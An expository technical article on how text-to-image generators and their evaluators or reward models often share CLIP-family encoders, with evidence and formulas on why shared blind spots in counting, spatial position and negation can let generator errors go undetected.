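# Shared errors between image generators and evaluators built on the same encoders

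## Where image generators and their evaluators use the same encoder

A text-to-image generator produces an image from a written prompt. It can produce far more images than anyone has time to look at, so developers also use an evaluator, a program that takes a prompt and an image and returns a score. Developers use the scores to compare generators, pick the best of several images, and train the next version of a generator.

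Image generators and the evaluators that grade their images usually don't learn language from scratch. They rely on an encoder, a pretrained network that turns text or images into vectors (lists of numbers) for other models to use. Only a handful of encoders are in wide use, so a generator and its evaluator can have a shared encoder, meaning either the same encoder or two descended from the same pretrained weights. If a shared encoder gives "four apples" and "five apples" nearly the same vector, the generator may draw the wrong number of apples and the evaluator may still score the image highly. How likely this is depends on what the two systems share, which varies considerably from pair to pair.

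### CLIP

The encoder that turns up most often is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP consists of two networks. A text encoder turns a caption into one vector t, and an image encoder turns an image into another vector v of the same length. The measure of how well they match is cosine similarity:

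cos(t, v) = (t · v) / (|t| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Training is contrastive, which means that CLIP learns by telling true pairs from false ones. Each step takes a batch of N pairs (Radford and colleagues used 32,768) and computes the cosine for all N² combinations of text and image. It then adjusts both networks to raise the N cosines of the true pairs and lower the N² − N others. For image i the loss is

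−log [ exp(cos(tᵢ, vᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(tⱼ, vᵢ)/τ) ]

and a matching term does the same for each caption against all the images. The temperature τ, which CLIP also learns, sets how sharply small differences in cosine count.

This objective gives some reason to expect trouble with number, position and absence. Radford and colleagues first tried to predict the exact words of each caption, found that too slow, and moved to what they considered an easier task, predicting which text as a whole belongs to which image. In a random batch, nearly all of the 32,767 wrong captions for a photograph of five apples are about something else, such as a harbour, a wedding or a football shirt, so recognizing apples is enough to pick the right one. A caption that said "four apples" would test counting, but it would be in the batch only by chance. The loss therefore does little to make either encoder represent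 the number, although this does not prove that the number is missing from the vectors.

CLIP comes in several sizes, with names such as ViT-L/14. ViT stands for vision transformer, the type of image network. The letter gives the size (B, L, H and bigG, in ascending order), and the number is the width in pixels of the patches into which the network cuts the image. Radford and colleagues' largest vision transformer is L/14. The H and bigG models come from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation that different people trained on different data.

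### How a generator uses the prompt

Most of the generators discussed here are diffusion models. During training, a program adds noise to an image and a network learns to predict that noise. To make an image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, often over several dozen steps. Stable Diffusion, an open family of generators, does this on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.

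The denoising network uses the prompt at every step. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* lists a fixed CLIP ViT-L/14 text encoder, which means that training the generator doesn't change the encoder's weights. The encoder outputs a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the denoising network takes in these vectors through cross-attention. Each position in the half-finished image computes a query, and each token supplies a key and a value. The position then takes in a mixture of the values, weighted by how well its query matches each key. This lets the token "apples" affect the region where apples are forming.

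Generators usually amplify the prompt's effect by classifier-free guidance. The network s makes one prediction with the encoded prompt c and another with an empty prompt ∅, then exaggerates the difference by a factor α. *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward* (2026) writes this for SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, as

s(x, ∅) + α [ s(x, c) − s(x, ∅) ]

where x is the noisy image. Everything the generator gets from the prompt is in c. If an encoder returned the same c for two prompts, the generator would produce the same distribution of images for both, whatever the value of α. Real encoders rarely go that far, since different words give at least slightly different vectors. What matters in practice is whether the difference is large and regular enough for the denoising network to have learned to use it.

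Later generators added encoders. In *SDXL* (2023), Podell, English and colleagues joined the outputs of CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG. Google's Imagen had instead replaced CLIP with T5-XXL, a language model trained on text alone. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), the Imagen paper, reports that CLIP and T5-XXL did about equally well on simple captions, but that human raters preferred T5-XXL on DrawBench, a set of harder, compositional prompts. In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), Esser, Kulal and colleagues combined all three encoders in Stable Diffusion 3. Version 3.5 kept them, and the file guide in Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3.5* (2024) marks both CLIP files "same as SDXL/SD3".

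Adding T5 reduces the generator's dependence on CLIP but does not end it. In the runs that Esser and colleagues used to choose a training method, they blanked each encoder's output independently 46.4% of the time, so the generator had at least one CLIP encoder and no T5 in about 36% of training steps, and T5 with no CLIP in about 12%. FLUX.1, another open generator, relies more on T5. *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025) reports that FLUX.1 takes its sequence of token vectors from T5 alone and uses CLIP only for a single summary vector.

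### How an evaluator arrives at a score

The simplest evaluator is CLIP itself. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, devised their metric to grade machine-written captions of photographs, and other researchers then turned it round to grade images made from prompts. For a caption vector c and an image vector v,

CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

The factor of 2.5 is cosmetic. Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative cosine, and their values ran from about 0 to 0.4, so the factor stretches them over most of the range from 0 to 1. They used CLIP ViT-B/32. Others leave out the factor or use larger versions of CLIP, so two papers that both report a "CLIP score" may have used different encoders.

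CLIPScore is quite good at detecting a wrong object. Hessel and colleagues paired true captions with copies in which one noun was wrong, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", and the true caption scored higher 87.2% of the time. CLIPScore is less reliable on composition. Lin, Pathak and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* that CLIP's text encoder can act as a "bag of words", so that "the horse is eating the grass" gets much the same encoding as "the grass is eating the horse".

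CLIPScore uses one pooled vector for the whole caption, while Stable Diffusion's cross-attention uses a vector for each token. Esser and colleagues note that the pooled vector keeps only coarse information about the text. So a generator and an evaluator can share an identical text encoder but use different outputs from it, and the token vectors may preserve a relation that the pooled vector loses.

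Reward models are evaluators that learn from human preferences. For PickScore, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, collected more than 500,000 comparisons through a web application in which people typed a prompt, got two images and chose one. PickScore has the same form as CLIP: the score s is the inner product of a text vector and an image vector, times a constant. Training converts the scores of the two images into a predicted probability that the user picks the first,

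p₁ = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂))

and adjusts the encoders until the predictions fit the choices. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, trained HPSv2 in the same way on 645,090 choices. Its predecessor, which *Human Preference Score* (2023) introduced, is a fine-tuned CLIP as well.

People can prefer an image that doesn't match the prompt correctly. Those who ranked images for HPSv2 considered both how well each image matched the prompt and how attractive it was, so an attractive image with the wrong number of apples could win. Kirstain and colleagues observed that PickScore often favours more pleasing images than unmodified CLIP does, "at times, at the cost of faithfulness to the prompt".

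*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds on BLIP, another pretrained image-and-text model. It combines text and image features by cross-attention, and a small network then reduces them to one number. Cross-attention lets the model relate parts of the text to parts of the image, whereas CLIP only compares a single embedding of each. In the paper's tests, a BLIP backbone predicted human preferences slightly better than a CLIP backbone (65.1% against 63.0%).

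A vision-language judge answers questions about an image. Lin and colleagues' VQAScore is the probability that such a model gives to the answer "Yes" when asked "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no." Their own judge, CLIP-FlanT5, feeds the output of CLIP's image encoder into FlanT5, a further-trained version of T5, and does not use CLIP's text encoder. If the image encoder's output did not contain information about how many apples there are, no language model could recover the number from it.

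Some evaluators do not use a learned overall score. GenEval, for example, runs an object detector on the image and checks the detected objects against the prompt.

### Selection and training on a score

Of the ways to use an evaluator, best-of-n selection takes the least compute. It involves generating n images for a prompt, scoring them all, and keeping the one with the highest score. Xu and colleagues show examples with n = 64. In Kirstain and colleagues' experiment, human raters preferred the image PickScore chose to the one unmodified CLIP chose 71.3% of the time.

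Reinforcement learning on a reward changes the generator itself. In each of many rounds, the generator makes images, the evaluator scores them, and an update makes high-scoring images more probable. Policy-gradient methods need only the score. Xu and colleagues' method, ReFL, which people often group with reinforcement learning, also uses the reward model's gradient. It runs a 40-step denoising process to a random point among the last ten steps, predicts the finished image from there, scores it with ImageReward, and sends the gradient back through the reward model into the generator. A second loss, on ordinary images and captions, keeps the generator near its original behaviour. In a method like this, updates from the reward depend on what the evaluator's encoder responds to, and carry no information about properties that leave its output unchanged.

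### Which system uses which encoder

Each entry in the table comes from the system's own paper or code, with two exceptions. The entries for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.0 and 2.1 come from the SDXL paper, which compares SDXL with those earlier models, and the entry for FLUX.1 comes from a paper on image editing that examined the model.

| System | Role | Encoder | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Generator | CLIP ViT-L/14 (text) | Podell and colleagues |
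| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 | Generator | OpenCLIP ViT-H (text) | Podell and colleagues |
| SDXL | Generator | CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG (text) | Podell and colleagues |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Generator | CLIP ViT-L/14 and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG (text), T5-XXL | Stability AI |
| FLUX.1 | Generator | T5 for tokens, CLIP for one summary vector | *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* |
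| Imagen | Generator | T5-XXL | *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* |
| CLIPScore, original version | Similarity metric | CLIP ViT-B/32 (text and image), unchanged | Hessel and colleagues |
| HPS | Reward model | CLIP ViT-L/14 (text and image), fine-tuned | *Human Preference Score* |
| HPSv2 | Reward model | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 (text and image), later layers fine-tuned | Wu and colleagues |
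| PickScore | Reward model | CLIP-H (text and image), fine-tuned | Kirstain and colleagues |
| ImageReward | Reward model | BLIP, partly fine-tuned | Xu and colleagues |
| VQAScore with CLIP-FlanT5 | Vision-language judge | CLIP (image) and FlanT5 | Lin and colleagues |

A generator and an evaluator that both use CLIP may use different versions of it. PickScore and HPSv2 are derived from the H-size OpenCLIP model, and the only generators in the table with that encoder are Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1. When someone uses PickScore to grade SDXL, the two systems have related encoders but share no weights. The older HPS, or a CLIP score computed with ViT-L/14, is much closer to SDXL. CLIP-FlanT5 avoids CLIP's text encoder but is related to Stable Diffusion 3.5 through T5.

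Some newer generators and evaluators both use vision-language models. Qwen-Image, which Alibaba released in 2025, reportedly takes its text features from Qwen2.5-VL, and HPSv3, the successor to HPSv2, reportedly starts from the older Qwen2-VL. These two models belong to the same family but have different weights. However, anyone who graded Qwen-Image's output by asking Qwen2.5-VL questions about it would be using the same model in both the generator and the evaluator.

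Researchers still use the older models and datasets. *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward* (May 2026) trains its generator from SDXL, and *Personalize at Test Time* (October 2026) fits reward models to the choices of 631 users in the Pick-a-Pic data.

### Degrees of sharing

The overlap is closest when the generator and the evaluator use identical weights. For example, to choose among 61 ways of training a generator, Esser and colleagues ranked the results by CLIP score and FID, a statistic that compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. They computed both metrics with CLIP ViT-L/14, and the generators encoded their prompts with the text half of the same model. The ranking may well be sound, because all 61 candidates used the same encoders and a shared weakness would favour none of them. But the two metrics could easily miss a failure common to all 61. Esser and colleagues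 also used GenEval and human raters to evaluate the finished model.

The link is looser when the generator's and evaluator's encoders come from the same pretrained model, with separate fine-tuning, as with HPSv2 and Stable Diffusion 2. For HPSv2, Wu and colleagues trained only the last 20 layers of the image encoder and the last 11 of the text encoder, for 4,000 steps at a low learning rate. PickScore's fine-tuning took less than an hour on eight GPUs. Such light fine-tuning probably leaves much of what the original encoder represents badly unchanged, unless the human choices used in training happen to correct it.

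Human preference comparisons may seldom teach a reward model about position, because of which models generated the images. Pick-a-Pic's images come from Stable Diffusion 2.1, versions of SDXL and a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, and about half of the images behind HPSv2 come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. A comparison can teach a reward model about position only if one image has the position right and the other has it wrong. In the GenEval results that Esser and colleagues list, Stable Diffusion 2.1 places objects correctly 7% of the time. If each image in a pair independently had that chance of being correct, only about 13% of pairs would contain exactly one correct image. In most of the rest, both images would be wrong, and the user would choose between them for other reasons.

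Systems that share no weights can still share training data. CompVis trained the first Stable Diffusion on subsets of LAION-2B, a public collection of web images with English captions. LAION-2B also appears in the file name of the OpenCLIP bigG encoder in a copy of the Stable Diffusion 3.5 files by the Hugging Face user cocktailpeanut. If web captions rarely include how many things are in an image or what is absent from it, a generator and an encoder trained on those captions will both have had few examples of either to learn from.

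The most indirect link is data filtering. Dataset builders use CLIP to score how well web images match their captions, then discard the poor matches. Galatolo, Cimino and Cogotti (2022) warned about this link in *TeTIm-Eval* when they compared five generators by CLIP score, because DALL-E 2 uses CLIP directly and Stable Diffusion's training data had been filtered with CLIP. Such a filter removes captions about the wrong object, but if CLIP is barely sensitive to number, the filter keeps an image of four apples captioned "five apples", and the generator learns from it. Later versions of the first Stable Diffusion also trained on images that an aesthetics predictor had rated highly, and the widely used aesthetics predictor runs on CLIP ViT-L, according to Kirstain and colleagues.

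### Three prompts

If a generator draws four apples for the prompt "five apples", a CLIP-type evaluator can mark the image down only if its text vectors differ between "four" and "five" and its image vectors differ in a corresponding way. If either difference is missing, the wrong image scores about as well as a correct one, and best-of-n selection chooses between them based on lighting or composition. Generators do make counting errors. On GenEval's counting prompts, Esser and colleagues report a success rate of 35% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 72% for their largest model after preference training at high resolution.

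Given the prompt "a cup left of a plate", the generator may put the cup on the right. The prompt has the same words as "a plate left of a cup", so a text encoder that records which words occur but little about their order gives both nearly the same vector. CLIP's training did not erase left and right by mirroring images, since Radford and colleagues altered them only by random cropping. Generators get position right less often than number, with success rates for position of 4% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 33% for the same large model.

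The prompt "a street with no cars" can cause a worse error. Captions mostly name what an image shows, so the word "cars" tends to move the text vector towards images of cars, and "no" may do little to offset this. The generator then draws cars. An evaluator with the same weakness may score that image above a correct one of an empty street. Best-of-n selection would then discard the correct image whenever an incorrect one was available, and training on the score would teach the generator to add cars.

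## Why a shared error goes undetected

Suppose an encoder gives "four apples" and "five apples" exactly the same vector z, and a generator gets nothing from the prompt except z. The generator then draws its images from one distribution for both prompts. No image contains exactly four and exactly five apples, so if a fraction p of the images have four, at most 1 − p have five. If both prompts are equally common, average accuracy is at most

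½ [p + (1 − p)] = 50%

however large or well trained the generator is. With k prompts that exclude one another the ceiling is 1/k, so an encoder that confused "three", "four", "five" and "six" would hold average accuracy to 25%.

If the shared encoder maps "four apples" and "five apples" to the same vector z, the evaluator gives an image of four apples the same score under either prompt, so no pass mark can accept it for "four apples" and reject it for "five apples". Best-of-n selection doesn't help, because the evaluator ranks any batch in the same order for both prompts, and the image it keeps can be right for only one of them. Training the generator on the score doesn't help either, because the updated generator still receives only z. An evaluator with a different text encoder could avoid this limit. If half the images had four apples and half had five, a batch of four would contain a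 correct one 94% of the time, and an evaluator that could tell the prompts apart and count the apples would find it.

The evaluator's image encoder can fail in a similar way. If images of four and five apples had the same image vector, the evaluator could not distinguish them even with perfect text vectors. But most generators do not use CLIP's image encoder, so this fault would make the evaluator miss the generator's error but would not cause that error.

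Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, turned the argument into a search method. They use the term "erroneous agreement" for cases where two inputs with different meanings produce the same output, so at least one output must be wrong. They searched two collections of captions for pairs that were very close in CLIP's text space but not according to a separate language model. GPT-4 then described the patterns it found in these pairs, including negation, number and spatial relations, and wrote new pairs to match. Of 100 new pairs, 80% led a generator to draw at least one wrong image, against about 20% for a baseline that started from random captions. The vectors in each pair were similar but not identical, so the experiment supports a looser version of the argument. It also doesn't show that the failures are specific to CLIP,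 since about 70% of a small set of such prompts failed on DeepFloyd, a generator that uses T5.

### Nearly identical vectors

The geometry of an encoder's vectors partly determines whether it merges two meanings. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, prove that an idealized version of CLIP would merge them. All its vectors have length 1, and the vector for an image of two objects must lie close to both objects' vectors and far from all others. They show that it must then point along the sum of the two. They treat an attribute such as "red" as a small shift in a fixed direction, so an image of a red car and a black ball gets the same vector, car + ball + red + black, as an image of a black car and a red ball. The proof assumes that "red" shifts every object's vector in nearly the same direction, which need not be true of a trained encoder.

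CLIP's image and text vectors both seem to encode which colour belongs to which object. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, trained linear classifiers to read the colour of a given object from CLIP's vector for a two-object scene or its caption. On simple shapes in eight colours, the classifiers were right 96% of the time from image vectors and 100% from text vectors, on combinations left out of training. Yet the cosine similarity between CLIP's image and caption vectors was higher for the true caption than for one with the colours swapped only 56% of the time.

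A generator can learn to use a small but regular difference between two vectors. Cosine similarity combines their components in a fixed way and can miss that difference. A CLIP-based evaluator can therefore miss a distinction that a generator draws correctly from the same text vector.

Number, position and negation may be harder to recover than colour. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, trained a T5 model to reconstruct captions from CLIP's single text vector. With CLIP ViT-L/14, it reproduced 82% of captions like "an orange cat" word for word, but only 18% of those like "a cat to the left of a dog", 3% of those like "two cats", and fewer than 1% of those like "a cat that is not to the left of a dog". Word-for-word matching is a strict test, since "three of shrimp" for "three shrimps" counted as a failure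 although the number was correct. A single vector can hold enough information to reconstruct most captions without numbers or negation, since T5 reconstructed 93% of them from an encoder that Kamath and colleagues trained for the purpose.

### What each system takes from the encoder

The argument also assumes that the generator gets a single vector. The closest real case is OpenAI's DALL-E 2, in which one network predicts a CLIP image vector from the caption and another turns that vector into an image. In *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) also gave the second network the caption directly. They hoped the network would learn from it what CLIP fails to capture, such as which attribute belongs to which object, but the caption helped little.

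Stable Diffusion takes in 77 token vectors, but CLIP's training directly uses only one of them, the vector of a token that marks the end of the text, according to *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026). Each token in CLIP's text encoder receives information only from the tokens before it, so meaning accumulates towards the end. *STEDiff* (2026) reports that a single end-of-text vector is enough to generate an image similar to the one from the full prompt, which suggests that the generator may rely on one vector more than its design implies. *Padding Tone* (2025) reports that masking all the other vectors lowered the average CLIP score only from 0.33 to 0.31 for Stable Diffusion 2 and from 0.34 to 0.30 for SDXL. However, the CLIP score would hardly fall if masking had destroyed information about the number or position of objects.

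A more direct test is to remove what the encoder adds to each word. In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) replaced each word's vectors with averages over unrelated sentences that had the same word in the same position. The averages keep the word and its position but lose what the encoder derived from the other words. With Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and FLUX.2, a vision-language judge usually rated images made from the averages at least as good as normal ones in 65% or more of comparisons. Normal images mostly reached 70–90% on the same measure. With Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, the figures for the averages on DrawBench were 0.2% and 4%.

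The newer generators, which use transformers for denoising, can apparently determine which objects "left of" relates. The two older ones depend on the encoder for this, so the shared-encoder argument applies more strongly to them. Their collapse may also be partly due to the averaged vectors, which are unlike any they were trained on. But when Spingarn and colleagues compared the two designs with the same T5 encoder, the gap persisted, at 68% against 26%.

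Evaluators also differ in which of the encoder's outputs they use, so a vision-language judge can get right what a CLIP score gets wrong, even when both use the same encoder. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, compared CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model that uses the same CLIP image encoder with unchanged weights. On pairs of photographs in which one object is to the left or right of another, CLIP's cosine similarity picked the right caption 49.0% of the time and LLaVA-1.5 did so 96.6% of the time. CLIP's score uses one summary vector for the image, while LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 vectors for different patches of it. Li and colleagues also trained two versions of LLaVA-1.5 in the same way, one with only the summary vector and one with all the patch vectors. The first scored 44.2% and the second 84.5%.

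### How often the two errors coincide

Since neither system fails on every prompt, what matters in practice is how often both fail on the same one. Let F be 1 if the generator's image for a prompt is wrong and 0 otherwise. Let B be 1 if the evaluator is blind on that prompt, meaning that it would not notice a wrong image, and 0 otherwise. The generator's failure rate is g, the average of F, and the evaluator's blindness rate is m, the average of B. An undetected failure occurs when both are 1, that is, when FB = 1. By the definition of covariance,

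P(F = 1 and B = 1) = gm + Cov(F, B)

The error correlation, phi, is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which for variables that are only ever 0 or 1 are √(g(1 − g)) and √(m(1 − m)). So the undetected failure rate is

u = gm + phi × √( g(1 − g) m(1 − m) )

If the generator produces a wrong image for a share g of prompts, and the evaluator is unable to detect such an error for a share m, then the share of undetected failures can't exceed the smaller of g and m, because an undetected failure requires both. It also can't fall below g + m − 1, or below zero.

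Take a generator that fails on 30% of prompts and an evaluator that is blind on 20%. The square root is then about 0.183.

| phi | Undetected failures, share of all prompts | Share of the generator's failures that go undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 11% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 51% |
| 0.76 (the maximum here) | 20% | 67% |

The maximum is below 1 because the two rates differ. Even if the evaluator is blind only where the generator fails, it still detects failures on the other 10% of prompts.

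The identical-vector argument implies a minimum for phi. If the evaluator's blind spot consists entirely of confused pairs such as "four apples" and "five apples", and both prompts in each pair are equally common, the generator fails on at least half of the blind prompts. In the example, at least 10% of all prompts are then undetected failures, so phi is at least about 0.22. A positive phi does not prove that a shared encoder is responsible, because some prompts, such as one for nineteen apples, may be hard for every generator and every evaluator.

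*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the same formula for two language models that judge the same fixed claims, where an undetected error is a false claim that both accept. It warns that choosing a more diverse second judge can lower the correlation but raise the error rate. This applies to image evaluators too. In the example, an evaluator that was blind on half of all prompts would also miss failures on 15% of prompts, even if its blind spots were uncorrelated with the generator's failures.

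When two systems judge a fixed set of claims, anyone who has the right answers can check whether each system was wrong on each claim. But when one system generates the images that the other evaluates, only the images with errors can show whether the evaluator misses errors. To test the evaluator on the other prompts, someone has to supply a wrong image, preferably a matched foil, which differs from a correct image in a single fact. Even then, the evaluator may detect foils more easily than the mistakes this generator actually makes. An evaluator might also catch some errors on a prompt and miss others. If the prompt asks for five apples, for example, it might notice the error in an image with two but not in one with four.

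It is often simpler to measure the miss rate on the generator's own errors and multiply it by g. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) does the equivalent for a system that generates claims about chemistry, checks them and regenerates those it flags. If e₀ is the error rate before checking, the error rate afterwards is

e₁ = e₀(1 − dr) + (1 − e₀)fb

where d is the detection rate on the system's own errors, r the chance that regeneration repairs a detected error, f the false-alarm rate on correct claims, and b the chance that regeneration then breaks one. With e₀ = 0.22, d = 0.82, r = 0.97 and few false alarms, the formula gives 4.5%, close to the 4% or so that the paper reports. No correlation term is needed, because d already reflects any overlap between the two sets of errors. But d belongs to one generator and one checker, and a new version of either calls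 for a new measurement. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's output than when both judge fixed claims, but their experiments cover only fixed claims.

### Blind evaluators and evaluators that prefer the error

An undetected failure is a missed chance to correct the generator, but it does not by itself make the generator worse. For example, if correct and incorrect images for a prompt get scores from the same distribution, the highest-scoring image is correct as often as one chosen at random, so best-of-n selection does not change accuracy.

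If each of 16 images independently had Stable Diffusion 2.1's 7% chance of placing objects correctly, the batch would contain at least one correct image 69% of the time. A perfect evaluator choosing one image from each batch would therefore raise accuracy to 69%. An evaluator that couldn't tell correct arrangements from wrong ones would leave it at 7%. An evaluator that always scored the wrong arrangement higher would choose a correct image only if all 16 were correct, which would almost never happen.

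Tests with matched foils can distinguish an evaluator that cannot detect an error from one that prefers it, but guessing does not always produce a score of 50%. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) considers judges that compare a correct text about an image with a copy containing a visual error. A judge that cannot see the image picks the correct text in (1 − t)/2 of the comparisons, where t is the share of ties. If a fifth of the comparisons are ties, it scores 40%, which could look like a slight preference for the error.

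A blind evaluator can also have a fixed preference between two captions. In Li and colleagues' left-right test, CLIP matched both photographs correctly in only 1.9% of pairs, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Its accuracy on single photographs was 49.0%, so it must have chosen the same caption for both photographs in about 94% of pairs. This bias favours one caption rather than wrong images, so it has no effect on best-of-n selection, where the prompt is the same for every image.

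CLIP can prefer the wrong image when a prompt contains a negation. *SpaceVLM* (Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi, 2025) shows that CLIP places "a picture of a dog but not on grass" near images that contain both a dog and grass. It also argues that no single vector can represent "not a cat", because images without cats vary too much for one vector to be close to all of them. But its proof sketch only rules out a vector whose similarity to all those images is above a positive cut-off. A vector pointing directly away from "cat" would give cat images negative scores and most other images scores around zero, which is enough to rank them. Kang and colleagues object to such a vector because it makes "not a cat" and "not a dog" no more alike than "cat" and "dog", but that matters little for scoring images. CLIP's preference for the excluded object therefore looks more like a result of its training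 than something its geometry makes unavoidable.

An evaluator can do harm without misreading the prompt, if it rewards some other feature that trades off against correctness. For instance, it might reward uncluttered images, and images with too few apples might tend to be less cluttered. Let C be an image's correctness and S its score, both normally distributed across the images for one prompt, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If their correlation is r, then

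C = rS + √(1 − r²) Z

where Z is independent of S and averages zero. Selection looks only at S, so the expected correctness of the image it keeps is r times the expected highest score. For 16 images the expected highest score is 1.77. With r = −0.2, best-of-16 lowers correctness by about 0.35 standard deviations. If half of all images counted as correct, about 36% of the selected ones would. The loss grows slowly with n, to about 0.50 standard deviations for best-of-100. Training on the score can go further, because it changes which images the generator produces.

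Even a little sensitivity to correctness prevents this loss. Suppose the score is aC + bA, where A is the rewarded feature, again with standard deviation 1, and its correlation with C is −0.2. The covariance between score and correctness is then a − 0.2b, so selection lowers correctness only if the evaluator gives the feature more than five times the weight it gives correctness. In a blind spot, a is zero, so selection lowers correctness if the feature has any positive weight.

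The correlation between score and correctness has to hold among images for the same prompt, because best-of-n selection compares only those images. The correlation across a whole benchmark can be positive even if the evaluator favours the wrong image on every prompt, because easy prompts may produce images that are both more correct and higher-scoring.

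## Tests of encoders and reward models on images with known content

Researchers can look for an evaluator's blind spots by testing it on images whose content someone has already checked. For example, they can have the evaluator score a photograph of a mug under a table with two captions, the true "a mug under a table" and the false "a mug on a table". The evaluator is right if it gives the true caption the higher score, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

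Using one image for both captions removes the effect of how attractive the image is. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, split a reward model's score for image x and caption c into two parts, r(x, c) = a(x) + f(x, c). Here a(x) is the image's average score over all captions and f(x, c) is the remainder. For a true caption c₁ and a foil c₂,

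r(x, c₁) − r(x, c₂) = f(x, c₁) − f(x, c₂)

because a(x) cancels. It does not cancel when a reward model compares two images for one prompt, so the model can often predict which image people preferred from style alone.

### Scores on composition, position and number

Su and colleagues converted several existing tests to this format. In *Winoground*, Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022) collected 400 sets of two images and two captions, where both captions have the same words in a different order. One pair of captions is "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" and "some plants surrounding a lightbulb". *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023) introduced the What'sUp test, which has 820 photographs of pairs of household objects in different positions. CV-Bench has questions about spatial relations and counts. CountBench has 540 web images, each showing two to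 ten of the same object. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Model | Winoground | What'sUp | CV-Bench relation | CV-Bench count | CountBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 55.4 | 48.9 | 53.5 | 57.8 | 82.6 |
| ImageReward | 56.8 | 52.0 | 51.8 | 55.6 | 63.4 |
| PickScore | 54.6 | 50.6 | 51.7 | 52.8 | 73.8 |
| HPSv2 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 48.9 | 56.2 | 79.9 |
| HPSv3 | 66.9 | 85.9 | 79.1 | 62.7 | 87.2 |
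| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.4 | 97.0 | 89.2 | 70.5 | 85.9 |

The first four models score between 48.9% and 53.5% on the two tests of position, What'sUp and CV-Bench relation, which is about chance. The CLIP in the table is probably the H-size OpenCLIP model, since Su and colleagues report the same accuracy on human preferences for it (57.1%) as Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) report for that model in *HPSv3*. PickScore and HPSv2 both started from H-size OpenCLIP weights, and fine-tuning on human preferences evidently did not enable either model to judge position.

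ImageReward does no better on position, although it is built on BLIP rather than CLIP. Two systems can therefore have the same weakness without a shared encoder, so a low score for a CLIP-based evaluator is not enough to show that CLIP's weights are the cause.

### What preference training does to a stronger model

HPSv3 does much better on position than the older models, but worse than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, on every test in the table except CountBench. Su and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-7B's probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the image was a good image of the caption as its score. It reached 83.4% on Winoground, compared with 66.9% for HPSv3. Su and colleagues conclude that training on preferences weakens the base model's visual skills.

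They treat Qwen2.5-VL-7B as HPSv3's base model, but Ma and colleagues state that they started from the older Qwen2-VL-7B and retrained all of its parameters. The comparison is therefore between HPSv3 and a newer version of its base model, and some of the gap may come from improvements between the two Qwen versions.

Su and colleagues' own training runs are better evidence. They trained two smaller vision-language models, Qwen3-2B and SmolVLM2, on about 120,000 pairs from the ImageReward data and tested each model before and after.

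| Test | Qwen3-2B before | Qwen3-2B after | SmolVLM2 before | SmolVLM2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 75.9 | 66.8 | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| What'sUp | 91.2 | 73.2 | 76.4 | 59.8 |
| CV-Bench relation | 87.3 | 78.9 | 69.0 | 55.5 |
| CV-Bench count | 60.4 | 59.0 | 62.6 | 59.3 |
| CountBench | 82.8 | 82.9 | 69.7 | 70.5 |
| Average of all eight visual tests | 85.4 | 78.4 | 76.1 | 69.4 |
| Human preferences | 55.3 | 66.3 | 55.7 | 58.4 |

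The loss of visual skill also appears with the right base model, but it mainly affects position and composition, while counting hardly changes. Lighter training, which adjusted fewer layers or restricted the size of the updates, preserved only slightly more of Qwen3-2B's visual skill and somewhat reduced its accuracy on preferences.

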